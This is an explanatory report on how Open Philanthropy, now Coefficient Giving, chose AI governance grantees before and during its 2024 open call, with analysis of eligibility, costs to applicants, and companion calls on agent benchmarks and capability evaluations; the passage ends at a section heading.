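# Open Philanthropy's Open Calls for AI Governance Proposals

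## How Open Philanthropy chose AI governance grantees before its open call

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds work on AI governance among many other causes. AI governance means the laws, policies, company practices and agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. For most of Open Philanthropy's history, its staff found AI governance grantees through referrals and their own contacts. In July 2024 they published a request for proposals, or open call, which invited anyone eligible to apply for funding on stated topics. That call closed in January 2026. Related calls covered tests of what AI systems can do, training and events, and technical safety research.

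A public call can bring a funder people and ideas it would not otherwise have found, but it can also give people who would have been funded anyway a new way to apply. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the funder made grants before the call.

### The funder and its idea of AI governance

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. The couple have given away more than $4 billion, according to Forbes India, and almost all of their grants follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Their early AI gifts included $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Decisions were informal in the first years,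 and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has recalled that the approval process "was an email to Cari".

By 2025 other donors had joined, committing more than $200 million that year, according to Forbes India. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) said the new name better suited a funder and adviser that works with many donors. Good Ventures remained the main source of money.

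Open Philanthropy uses "AI governance" broadly but funds a narrow part of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated grants in this area, explained the approach in late 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He included norms, politics and institutions of every kind, inside and outside government, but wanted work that would improve the outcome of "transformative AI", which he defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. The main worry was catastrophe, which the 2024 *Request for proposals* said could come from people deliberately misusing advanced AI or from humanity losing control of powerful systems that act on their own.

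### From first contact to renewal

Many grants began when people in a field told the staff about a group that needed money, Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an early account that Open Philanthropy updated in March 2017. In other cases a program officer, the staff member responsible for the field, looked for a group, usually with a particular project in mind. Open Philanthropy hired some program officers partly for their existing networks.

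The next step was a phone call of about an hour. Open Philanthropy had no standard application and rarely asked for a formal proposal. The grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it, used the call to judge whether the project might fit. If so, the investigator noted the amount, other sources of income, the likely risks and what made the grant special, then asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest". Toner explained that this step kept groups from spending a lot of time making the case for a grant the funder did not want.

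The investigation itself typically took one to three months and two to ten hours of the grantee's time. The investigator requested documents where useful, spoke to other people and wrote up the case. Senior staff then gave or withheld "conditional approval", generally within one or two weeks. They reviewed the case more or less closely depending partly on how much they trusted the investigator. Under the "50/40/10 rule" that Toner reported, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could go to grants they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks.

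Open Philanthropy generally recommended grants to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carried out legal checks, made the final decision and paid the grant. The partners accepted more than 99.5% of over 3,500 recommendations, so in practice Open Philanthropy made the decision when it gave conditional approval. In 2023 the median time from that approval to payment was 25 days for US nonprofits, 23 for individuals, 47 for international grantees and 52 for universities.

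After a grant was paid, the investigator spoke with the grantee about every six months. Open Philanthropy has said these conversations were central to its thinking about renewal. A renewal still needed its own investigation, though sometimes a faster one. Existing grantees therefore had regular contact with the person who would argue for their next grant.

### The grants made by 2020

In a footnote to his review, Muehlhauser listed every grant he and his colleagues had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance, 37 in all from 2015 to 2020. He roughly estimated that 22 went almost entirely to governance work, while 11 supported organizations where governance was a minor part of the work, such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

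Six organizations received 21 of the 37 grants. Five went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, four each to the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), three each to 80,000 Hours and the Wilson Center, and two to the research group AI Impacts. Muehlhauser marked 11 of the 37 as renewals or expansions. Open Philanthropy also funded some individuals more than once. It paid for the political scientist Allan Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and it supported a researcher named Lohn in 2020 both directly and through the RAND Corporation.

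Open Philanthropy still found new grantees by invitation. Of the 17 grants dated 2020, ten are under names that do not appear in earlier years, including MIT, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and the World Economic Forum. That count overstates the number of new grantees, because two of the ten are the Lohn grants and another went to Oxford University, the home of an existing grantee. Most of the newcomers were well-known universities, think tanks and consultancies, the kind of institution that a well-connected program officer in Washington or Oxford would meet through ordinary work.

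The number of grants also varied, from two in 2019 to 17 in 2020. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending depended on staff time and especially on which opportunities were "available and discovered" in a given year. With this method, good projects could go unfunded because nobody on a small staff had come across them.

### The case for choosing by invitation

Toner mainly argued that if one well-informed person makes most of the decision, the funder can back long-term or risky work that lacks the evidence a committee would ask for. Each extra person who has to understand the case makes that harder. In her account, staff also wrote the summary of the case for the grant, so the grantee did not have to tailor a document to one more funder.

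In AI governance, the staff had a further reason for care, which was doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty." Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. Muehlhauser used this to explain how he chose goals, not how he found grantees, but a funder that believes a bad policy project could do real damage will also want to know the people who run it.

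He also thought that few people were available. He wrote that most people working on AI governance did not focus on transformative AI because the subject was speculative and beyond most planning horizons. If he was right, an open call would have meant reading many proposals to find a few that fit.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason to choose grantees without an open call, because a funder can keep applications to an open call private too. Open Philanthropy promised never to share another organization's private information without permission, and said it would fund an outstanding project without discussing it publicly if the downsides of publicity were serious enough. These assurances matter to groups that advise officials.

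Nonprofit Quarterly's *Scaling the Wall* named four other respected foundations that also did not accept unsolicited proposals. One was the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, which preferred to develop long-term projects with partners that matched its strategy.

### The case against it

Researchers whom Open Philanthropy did not already know had little chance of getting its attention. As late as April 2024, three months before the governance call, Open Philanthropy said on its website that it had no formal process for unsolicited proposals, expected to fund very few of them and might not reply. Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*, a profile written for grantseekers, repeated this warning. A researcher without a mutual acquaintance could write in, but had no form to complete and no date by which to expect an answer.

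Evidence from the funder's early years also suggested that searching quietly misses opportunities. GiveWell (2014) reported from its work on the Open Philanthropy Project that the interest it showed in a cause, including its perceived willingness to pay, was "a major driver" of the opportunities it found. People bring projects to a funder they believe will fund them, and some develop those projects only then. The 2014 post argued for committing publicly to causes and did not discuss open calls, but an open call shows willingness to pay about as clearly as a funder can.

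Staff opinion also affected who received grants. Toner's list of the most compelling kinds of grant included support for a person or organization that seemed especially competent "and/or aligned with our values". Muehlhauser said that he and his colleagues had no concrete list of the policy goals they favored, because their expectations were still changing. Outsiders, who had no ordinary way to apply, therefore could not find out exactly what the staff wanted. Past grants gave fewer clues after September 2016, when Open Philanthropy stopped publishing detailed write-ups by default, as its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* explains. The staff did not require grantees to agree with them, though they chose which dissenting views to hear. Muehlhauser said he would fund useful work whether or not the grantee cared about transformative AI, and his list includes the Electronic Frontier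 Foundation, a digital rights group with quite different concerns.

### Public calls before 2024

Other parts of Open Philanthropy had run public calls for years before 2023, and some of these touched on governance.

The earliest of them offered scholarships to people exploring careers in AI policy. Open Philanthropy publicly sought applications and awarded $593,540 in March 2020 (*Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*). Muehlhauser's list almost certainly records this as "Scholarships", so even that list includes the result of an open call. A later program, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, trained applicants in policy work on AI and biotechnology and helped them find posts in government offices and Washington think tanks. All 15 finalists in its first year secured a post. In October 2021, Bergal posted *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), which advertised up to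 five years of support for doctoral students, to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, well outside the funder's usual circle.

In July 2021, Bergal and Zabel (2021), in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, invited proposals for projects such as summer schools, podcasts and magazines that would enlarge the community of people trying to improve the long-term future. Applicants filled in a short pre-proposal, and there was no deadline. In October, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Anyone was eligible for up to $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy paid out $16,604,737 in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Recipients included researchers at universities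 such as Stanford and the Technion.

These calls allow a check on two of the arguments for invitation. One is that open calls attract few suitable people. A year after the outreach call, *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* (Rose, 2022) reported on 94 applications, about 24 of which had nothing to do with the subject. Of the remaining 70, Rose and his colleagues had funded 25, more than a third, with grants totaling over $5 million. They had rejected 28 and referred 15 to two other funds; one was still under review and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. Rose also wrote that the program was limited by the number and quality of applications, not by money. So the call did attract people worth funding, though fewer than the staff wanted. It is uncertain how far this applies to governance, because a poor summer school is easier to spot,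 and probably less dangerous, than a poor policy idea.

The other argument for invitation is speed. The typical stages of an invited grant add up to between a little over two months and about four and a half, from first conversation to payment. For the alignment call, proposals were due on 10 January 2022 and final decisions were planned for late March, before payment. On paper the difference is small. Invitation is clearly faster in exceptional cases, because Open Philanthropy could finish an investigation in a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if it already knew the organization well, which again favors existing grantees.

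In 2023 Open Philanthropy's application page listed six public programs, covering student organizers, career changes, outreach, university courses, undergraduate scholarships and translation. None clearly fitted a think tank with an idea for regulating AI developers. On 17 July 2024, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (Hazell, 2024) announced a general call for AI governance proposals, open to organizations as well as individuals. Open Philanthropy continued to make grants by invitation during the call and after it ended. When the call closed on 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* said staff would spend more of their time on proactive grantmaking, in which the funder decides what work is missing and looks for people to do it.

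### Four tests of a broader field

"Broadening the field" can mean several things, and an open call may achieve one of them without the others.

The first test is whether the call reached people with serious proposals whom the staff did not already know. A large number of applications is weak evidence by itself, because some may be irrelevant, as 24 were in the outreach call. Better evidence would be the share of suitable applications from people with no earlier contact with the funder, or from countries and professions that its networks seldom reached.

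The second measure is new grantees, meaning people or organizations with no earlier grant from Open Philanthropy in its public records. It is simple to apply, but it can easily count familiar people as new. A new institute run by a former grantee's staff would count, and so would a familiar researcher at a new university, like Dafoe at Oxford in 2018. The records are also incomplete, because Open Philanthropy leaves some grants out of its database, as Inside Philanthropy notes.

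A third test is whether the grants cover new topics and views. This needs its own test because new organizations can continue the same research with the same assumptions, and an old grantee can take up a question that nobody had funded before. The 2020 review provides a baseline. It emphasized how AI might develop, ways to gain high assurance that advanced systems are safe, training people for the field, and advice to governments about competition between great powers. Funding work that disputes the importance of catastrophic risk would be a clearer sign of breadth than funding one more report on these topics.

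The last test is the share of the money that goes to first-time grantees. Twenty grants of $200,000 to first-time grantees total $4 million, and a single large renewal can exceed that. If the funder's total spending also grows, first-time grantees can receive more money than before but a smaller share. Calculating the share requires both the amount that went to first-time grantees and the total for AI governance, including grants that began with an invitation.

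All four tests depend on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the open call. For single grants, Toner wanted to know whether a group would find the money elsewhere, and she described paying only part of a request, partly to see whether other funders would step in. For an open call, the alternative is the same program officers spending the same budget through their contacts, which is how they added about ten names to the governance list in 2020. If they would have met a first-time 2025 grantee at a conference six months later, that grantee still passes the second test, but the call only brought the grant forward by a few months.

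## What the July 2024 call for AI governance proposals asked for

Hazell announced the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the form open indefinitely and planned to judge submissions as they arrived. Staff edited the page occasionally while the call was open but did not change its core. When the call closed, the first five subject areas had the same wording as in Hazell's original post.

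Open Philanthropy justified the call by arguing that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within the next 15 years. Besides misuse and loss of control, it mentioned in a footnote the danger that AI might speed up technological change sharply enough to disrupt global institutions and the balance of power between states.

### The six subject areas

Technical AI governance came first on the list. It means technical work that makes governance measures more feasible or effective, or that answers technical questions for people making governance decisions. Open Philanthropy gave five examples:

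- compute governance, which uses control over the specialized chips that train AI systems as a way to govern the systems themselves
- evaluations of what models can do
- technical safety and security standards for developers
- cybersecurity for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- transparency mechanisms that preserve privacy, so that a developer could show outsiders what it is doing without giving away secrets

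Another area was policy development, where staff wanted people to work out government policy ideas in enough detail for officials to debate and implement them. Under frontier company policy, they wanted the same for practices that companies building the most advanced AI could adopt voluntarily or a government could impose. Their examples included "red lines" for scaling up models, outside audits, incident reporting procedures, and "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take a particular precaution if its model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

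International AI governance covered ways to reach broad agreements among many countries and improve cooperation among the most important states. Law covered liability, antitrust, drafting AI legislation, and finding existing legal tools that could put a general governance idea into practice.

Strategic analysis and threat modeling was the most speculative area. A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen. Staff also wanted work on timelines (when transformative AI might arrive), takeoff speeds (how quickly AI might then improve), and reference class forecasting, which estimates the chance of an event from similar past events.

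A project could cover more than one area, and staff would consider exceptional proposals outside all six if they related to catastrophic risk. Law and the internal rules of AI companies look like the clearest additions to what Muehlhauser's 2020 review emphasized. Open Philanthropy already supported strategic analysis and advice to governments.

### What Open Philanthropy excluded

Open Philanthropy declined to fund AI governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It also turned away proposals that better fitted one of its other AI calls, such as the calls on evaluations and training.

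The first exclusion was large because of the scale of change the funder had in mind. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people misunderstood the term. Talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He acknowledged that it was "very contentious" to think AI had a reasonable chance of starting such a transition within decades.

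Many researchers who would describe their subject as AI governance were therefore outside the call's scope. A study of biased hiring software, or of copyright in training data, would have needed a convincing link to a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a wide range of projects might improve the outcome as AI spreads through society, but said it was focusing on catastrophic risk.

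Staff also referred individuals seeking funding for graduate study, unpaid internships or a career change to a separate program. For-profit companies could apply, but staff expected to fund them only rarely and only for restricted projects.

### Four types of proposal

Applicants could propose a research project, a training or mentorship program, general support for an existing organization, or something else.

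Research could mean a technical project, a policy report, a legal analysis or an academic paper. Open Philanthropy said researchers could usefully test the evidence for an important claim about risk, collect expert opinions on it, or obtain forecasts. They could also fill in the details of a popular but vague idea, or study how people managed dangerous technologies in the past. Open Philanthropy also invited arguments that a current policy proposal was unfeasible or unwise, which could include proposals it liked.

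Staff wanted the scope to be realistic and clear. A good research proposal would usually identify an audience, perhaps a place to publish, the questions the research would try to answer, and some related questions it would not address. As a quick test of usefulness, staff suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

Training programs could prepare people for AI governance jobs or help people already in government and industry understand advanced AI. The conditions were looser than for research. Staff expected a successful program to have a solid track record, a compelling case that it would reduce catastrophic risk, or both.

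General support was the hardest type of funding to get, because unrestricted grants are harder to assess. An organization needed a record of relevant work, evidence of sound finances and planning, and plans similar to what it had already done well. Open Philanthropy counted university labs and projects sponsored by another body as organizations. It could give general support only to US charities, their foreign equivalents, and US social welfare organizations, which have more freedom to lobby than charities do.

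The last type covered specific projects that fitted none of these descriptions, such as conferences, a database of AI incidents, a website tracking companies' safety commitments, and rewards for people who find security flaws. Staff thought these proposals were less likely to succeed by default.

### Six criteria and the usual first grant

Open Philanthropy did not publish scores or weights. Staff said they judged applications as a whole, and listed six considerations.

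The first was the theory of change, the applicant's account of how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. The second was track record, which could include evidence of promise as well as past success. The third was strategic judgment. Staff valued people who decide well under uncertainty, explain how they reached their conclusions, and consider how big a problem is as well as whether it exists.

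The fourth criterion was project risks. Applicants had to identify the important ways a project could fail or do harm, and staff specifically discouraged listing every conceivable risk. This fits the worry Muehlhauser had described in 2020 that well-meant policy work could backfire. The fifth was cost-effectiveness, which covered both a project's budget and the time it would take from evaluators and collaborators.

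Open Philanthropy staff typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in total. They would then consider renewing the grant, possibly at a larger size, and might add money early if a project was clearly succeeding. No type of proposal had a fixed maximum.

Staff concentrated on the first three criteria when they read an EOI, the first form, which was meant to take no more than an hour. Two of these criteria, track record and strategic judgment, concern the applicant more than the project. A program officer may already have a view on both for someone they have worked with or met several times, while a stranger had to demonstrate both on the form. Known applicants therefore had an advantage even if staff applied the criteria fairly.

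### From the first form to payment

Staff began with an expression of interest to save time for applicants and themselves. If they liked it, they typically asked for a full proposal. If they liked that too, they introduced the applicant to a grant investigator, and the two developed the plan and budget together. The application then followed much the same path as an invited grant.

The table combines the call's targets with the later stages described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a guide published after Open Philanthropy changed its name.

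| Stage | Applicant's time | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| EOI | Up to 1 hour | Within 3 weeks, most within 1 |
| Full proposal | 2 to 6 hours | Within 3 weeks, most much sooner |
| Investigation | About 20 hours | 1 to 3 months |
| Conditional approval | Usually none | Often 1 to 2 weeks |
| Payment | Varies | Median of 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 for universities abroad (2024) |

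If each reply took the full three weeks, a US nonprofit would wait about three and a half to five and a half months from expression of interest to payment, not counting the time spent writing the full proposal. A university outside the United States would wait nearly two months longer. Some applicants could move faster, because Coefficient Giving sometimes takes a proposal from an open call directly to conditional approval.

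The 20-hour estimate for an investigation is newer than Open Philanthropy's estimate of two to ten hours. A successful applicant would therefore spend between five and 27 hours on the first three stages, depending mainly on which estimate is more accurate.

Open Philanthropy promised to answer every EOI but said it would not give feedback in most cases, because it expected many submissions and wanted to spend its limited staff time on the promising ones. In October 2024 it also raised its standard for advancing applications because the number it received had overwhelmed its staff. The lack of feedback probably hurt newcomers more than others. Rejected applicants could not tell whether the problem was the topic, the plan or their own record, and those outside the funder's circle had nobody to ask.

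Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams could compensate people who had spent significant time on a grant that the funder then declined. The usual offer was up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours and up to $250 for each further hour, so someone who spent 20 hours could receive up to $5,000. Payment was at the funder's discretion, and the policy did not specify which teams could offer it. The policy is unlikely to have covered a one-hour EOI.

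### What 100 applications would cost

Suppose 100 people submit an EOI and staff invite 20 of them to write a full proposal. The EOIs take 100 hours and the proposals take 40 to 120 hours, depending on their complexity, so applicants spend a total of 140 to 220 hours before any investigation starts.

If the funder had asked all 100 applicants for a full proposal at the start, the applicants would have spent 200 to 600 hours in total. The short form saves them at least 60 hours and perhaps nearly 400. Most of the saving goes to the 80 rejected applicants, who each spend one hour instead of two to six.

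If staff set a stricter bar and invite only ten people instead of 20, the total falls to between 120 and 160 hours. But applicants still spend 100 hours on EOIs, so they collectively spend ten hours for each invitation instead of five. Each person rejected early loses little time, but together those hours add up.

These figures are optimistic. Open Philanthropy based its estimates on applicants who already had a plan and, for the full proposal, had worked out the details. Someone who developed an idea because of the call would spend much longer. That time could be well spent if another funder supported the idea, but without feedback the applicant might not know whether to keep trying.

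### How open was the text?

Anyone in any country could apply, whether they worked at a university, a nonprofit, a company or alone. Open Philanthropy warned only that grants to organizations without US charitable status would need extra checks and that some countries restrict foreign funding. It encouraged applications from people with diverse backgrounds, especially women and people of color. Open Philanthropy had earlier discouraged unsolicited proposals, so offering a form and promising a reply was a substantial change.

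Staff also welcomed disagreement. They expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from those of most of the funder's AI staff, who disagreed with each other on many points. By the time the call closed, Open Philanthropy had added that AI governance was a bipartisan issue and that it welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum. Applicants still had to argue in terms of catastrophic risk, though, and the call said that familiarity with the staff's broad perspective would probably improve their chances. Staff suggested 11 readings, including the argument that the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover.

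For research, Open Philanthropy staff wanted a leader with a record of high-quality work. They generally preferred applicants who worked with a think tank or academic lab because, they said, institutions help to plan, carry out and publicize research. A person without a record could succeed with an especially promising and well-defined project, and staff suggested adding experienced advisers.

Open Philanthropy discouraged new organizations, but staff would consider one set up to run a single focused project. They generally opposed new organizations with broad or multiple aims because they thought a young group should become good at one thing before adding others. This is sensible advice, but it meant that anyone who wanted to found a think tank with a different outlook from existing ones would have had to begin with one project.

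Open Philanthropy thought other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy, should ideally support anything under $200,000 a year. People could still apply for smaller amounts if other funders had rejected them. This minimum suited organizations and research teams much better than the independent researchers the call also invited, who might need only $90,000 for a year's salary.

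The examples leaned the same way. For training, Open Philanthropy listed eight existing programs, and it had almost certainly supported at least five of the organizations running them before the call:

- The Wilson Center received $2,011,251 in January 2022 for training congressional staff and other policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center*.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI received $1.5 million in general support from Open Philanthropy, after an earlier grant in December 2021.
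- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $828,049 from Open Philanthropy.
- BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, had received support in July 2023, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact*.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service received $11.8 million from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2023, according to Granted AI, a grant-search company that compiles tax filings.

A sixth, the Talos Network, trains people for careers in European AI policy. Good Ventures dates Talos's first grant from Open Philanthropy to July 2024, the month the call opened. Investigating a grant usually takes at least a month, so the investigation probably began before the call opened.

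Staff may have chosen these examples because they knew them well. Applicants could see from them what good work looked like, and that the funder was looking for more of what it already supported. Staff said their list of examples was incomplete, and the research list was more varied. It included reports on semiconductor supply chains and tort law as well as papers on regulating AI companies.

These rules and preferences favored newcomers to Open Philanthropy who had a good record in another field, such as a law professor or a security specialist at a think tank. A young independent researcher with a small project, or a group that thought catastrophic risk was the wrong priority, had much less reason to apply. If the call worked as its text suggests, most new grantees would already have experience in research or policy.

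Besides Hazell's post, Open Philanthropy (2024) announced the call in its own newsletter, and the call later appeared on the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. All three reached people who already followed the funder or the movement. Others may have passed the announcement on, but these channels alone would not bring in many people from outside that audience.

### The other donors

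An application could also lead to funding from other philanthropists. Open Philanthropy said that more than 20 had asked to hear about opportunities it recommended, and applicants could choose whether to let staff share their materials. Staff said that agreeing to this made an application "substantially more likely to be funded".

According to a footnote, each of these donors gave far less to the issue than Open Philanthropy did, was typically interested in only a narrow range of projects, and usually had other advisers. Together they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. Even so, staff thought these donors' combined giving in this area would probably exceed $50 million in 2024. Staff also estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk from AI was probably under $200 million a year. If both estimates cover the same work, these donors may have supplied more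 than a quarter of the total.

The $50 million included grants that the donors would have made without the call, so it was not the call's budget. The footnote had no estimate of how many applicants these donors funded. An applicant whom Open Philanthropy rejected might still have received money from one of them through the call, and that grant might never appear in Open Philanthropy's database. Counts based on the database could therefore miss some of the call's effect, possibly including grants to people whose ideas were unusual enough to interest a different donor.

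### Why past grantees had a separate route

Open Philanthropy advised anyone it had funded before to contact the grant investigator who handled their most recent request. The investigator would suggest the next step, which might be an EOI or a different process.

This was reasonable, because a group gets better advice from an investigator who already knows it than from a form, and it doesn't have to explain itself again. The arrangement also kept some renewals out of a crowded queue. But past grantees could discuss their idea with someone before writing anything, while newcomers had only the form and usually got no explanation if they were rejected.

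The separate route also means that the call's results may not represent the funder's whole portfolio. If the funder made 20 grants through the call, 14 of them to first-time grantees, and another 30 through direct contact, three of them to first-time grantees, then first-time grantees would receive 70% of the grants from the call but only 34% of all 50. Most of the funder's grants would still go to groups it had funded before.

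Grant dates are not enough to tell which grants came from the call. BlueDot Impact received $4,977,548 in general support in August 2024, according to Good Ventures, a few weeks after the call opened. It was an existing grantee and one of the call's examples, and the funder classed the grant under capacity building. The discussions very likely started before July, so counting every AI grant after 17 July 2024 as a result of the call would wrongly include this one.

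## The companion calls on evaluations, capacity building and technical safety

Between November 2023 and February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened five other public calls for applications to fund work related to AI governance.

| Call | Opened | Topics | Budget | Grant size | First step | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks | November 2023 | Tests of how well AI agents do real-world tasks | Not stated; $25 million awarded | $300,000 to $3 million | EOI | None stated | Closed July 2024 |
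| Real-world impacts | November 2023 | Trials, surveys and forecasts of the effects of language models | Not stated; $2 million awarded | Not stated | EOI | None stated | Closed May 2024 |
| Capacity building | August 2024 | Training, events, groups and media | Not stated | No set range | Application form | None | Open in March 2026 |
| Capability evaluations | Early 2025 | Harder tests, better methods, outside access to models | Not stated | $200,000 to $5 million | EOI | 1 April 2025 | Closed April 2025 |
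| Technical safety | February 2025 | Research on making AI systems safe | About $40 million | $50,000 to $5 million | 300-word EOI | 15 April 2025 | Closed; late EOIs until July 2025 |

On its pages for these calls, Open Philanthropy reported the total awarded for only the two oldest, and did not report how many applications or first-time grantees any of them had. Evidence about whom the calls reached has to come from individual grants and staff remarks.

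### Benchmarks for AI agents

The two oldest calls opened on 10 November 2023, when Ajeya Cotra announced them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). Cotra oversaw the funder's grants for research that could clarify the risks from AI. Experts disagreed sharply about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some expected systems built from these models to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries.

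Open Philanthropy argued that good decisions about safety, security and regulation depended on accurate forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do. Existing benchmarks, the standardized sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, could not settle disagreements about the risks of AI. Most tested how accurately a chatbot answered self-contained questions. Staff cited a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which experts who worried about AI and experts who did not made the same predictions about scores on two well-known benchmarks. Scores that matched those predictions would give neither group a reason to change its mind.

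Staff wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make a skeptic take catastrophic risk more seriously, and a low score would reassure a worried expert for the time being. They limited the call to AI agents, which they defined as a language model combined with a program that carries out the model's chosen actions, such as opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. Grantees had to produce a set of tasks and at least one agent's results on them. Staff excluded studies of whether models are fair, are ethical, or refuse harmful requests.

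Staff summed up good benchmark design as "the three Cs". One was construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how closely a measurement reflects what the tester cares about. A life satisfaction questionnaire has poor construct validity if unhappy people give cheerful answers to look good. Staff cared about real-world effects, so they preferred tasks from actual professions and set a higher bar for benchmarks based on video games.

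They also wanted some consequential tasks. The hardest ones should take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours.

The last C was a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as systems improve. Scores on several older benchmarks had jumped quickly from under 10% to over 50%, and such jumps give regulators little warning. Staff suggested giving partial credit. An expert could rate how close an agent came to finishing, from 0 to 100, or testers could count how often a person had to help. Designers could also split a hard task into parts. A phishing test, for example, could score an agent separately on researching a target, writing the email and copying a login page.

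In exchange for realism, staff would accept as few as ten or twenty tasks, even if each cost thousands of dollars to run, needed human graders and gave different results on different runs. That trade-off makes sense for an early warning, but a regulator enforcing a rule would probably need a test that gives consistent results.

Open Philanthropy considered the objection that hard benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500K AI safety grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized at least two of the grants for going to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the project, described his goal as building intelligent agents.

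The same grant is a mildly encouraging sign of the call's reach, because it suggests that machine-learning researchers outside the AI safety community applied. But two grants are a small sample, and a professor who is new to AI safety may work at a university that is already a grantee.

In the call, staff recommended tasks and tools from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They disclosed in a footnote that Cotra was married to Paul Christiano, who had founded and formerly run the research center where METR began. The disclosure concerned an example in the text, not an award, but it shows how small the field of agent evaluation was in 2023.

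The call closed on 26 July 2024, nine days after the governance call opened. If every grant was within the expected range, $25 million would have paid for between nine and 83 projects. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that Britain's and America's AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, had used two of the resulting benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is good evidence that the call produced something useful for governance, though the researchers might have done the same work with money from elsewhere.

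### What language models change in practice

A benchmark score is useful to a policymaker only if someone can connect it to events outside the test. Open Philanthropy's other call from November 2023, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, could fund that work. The call suggested randomized trials of whether AI makes workers more productive, surveys of users, and interviews with people deploying agents in companies. It cited a GitHub study in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server in about one hour instead of two.

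Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which experts estimate what real-world effects would follow if AI reached a certain benchmark score. A government could use such a forecast to judge, before a result arrives, how worried to be about it.

The call closed on 3 May 2024 after awarding $2 million in grants, 8% of the benchmark call's total. One grant funded a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy had warned that it was more likely to reject proposals to this call, because it expected them to vary more in how well they served its priorities. The small total could reflect strict selection, weak proposals or few applicants, but it is hard to tell which without knowing how many applications the call received.

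### Better capability evaluations

By 5 February 2025, Open Philanthropy had opened a new call, which Catherine Brewer largely drafted with Alex Lawsen. This time the link to governance was explicit. If-then commitments work only if someone can measure the abilities that trigger them. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Open Philanthropy worried that evaluation methods were not mature enough to measure those abilities.

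The criteria for a good benchmark had changed since 2023. Benchmarks now had to address a specific way that AI could cause a global catastrophe, such as by attacking computer systems, automating AI research or undermining human oversight. The hardest tasks should challenge world-class experts and take them days, whereas before it had been enough for them to take a typical expert a few hours. Construct validity was still required. Continuous scoring was desirable but no longer one of the main criteria.

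The call asked for harder tests because models were improving quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out, and by the time of the call OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model. Staff also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, not only rule it out. Cybench, for example, measures skills that a serious attacker would need, but does not test whether an AI can find the most valuable unknown flaws in software. A low score on Cybench is therefore some reassurance, but a model with a high score may or may not be dangerous, and a government would need a harder test before it acted.

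#### Why a score can mislead

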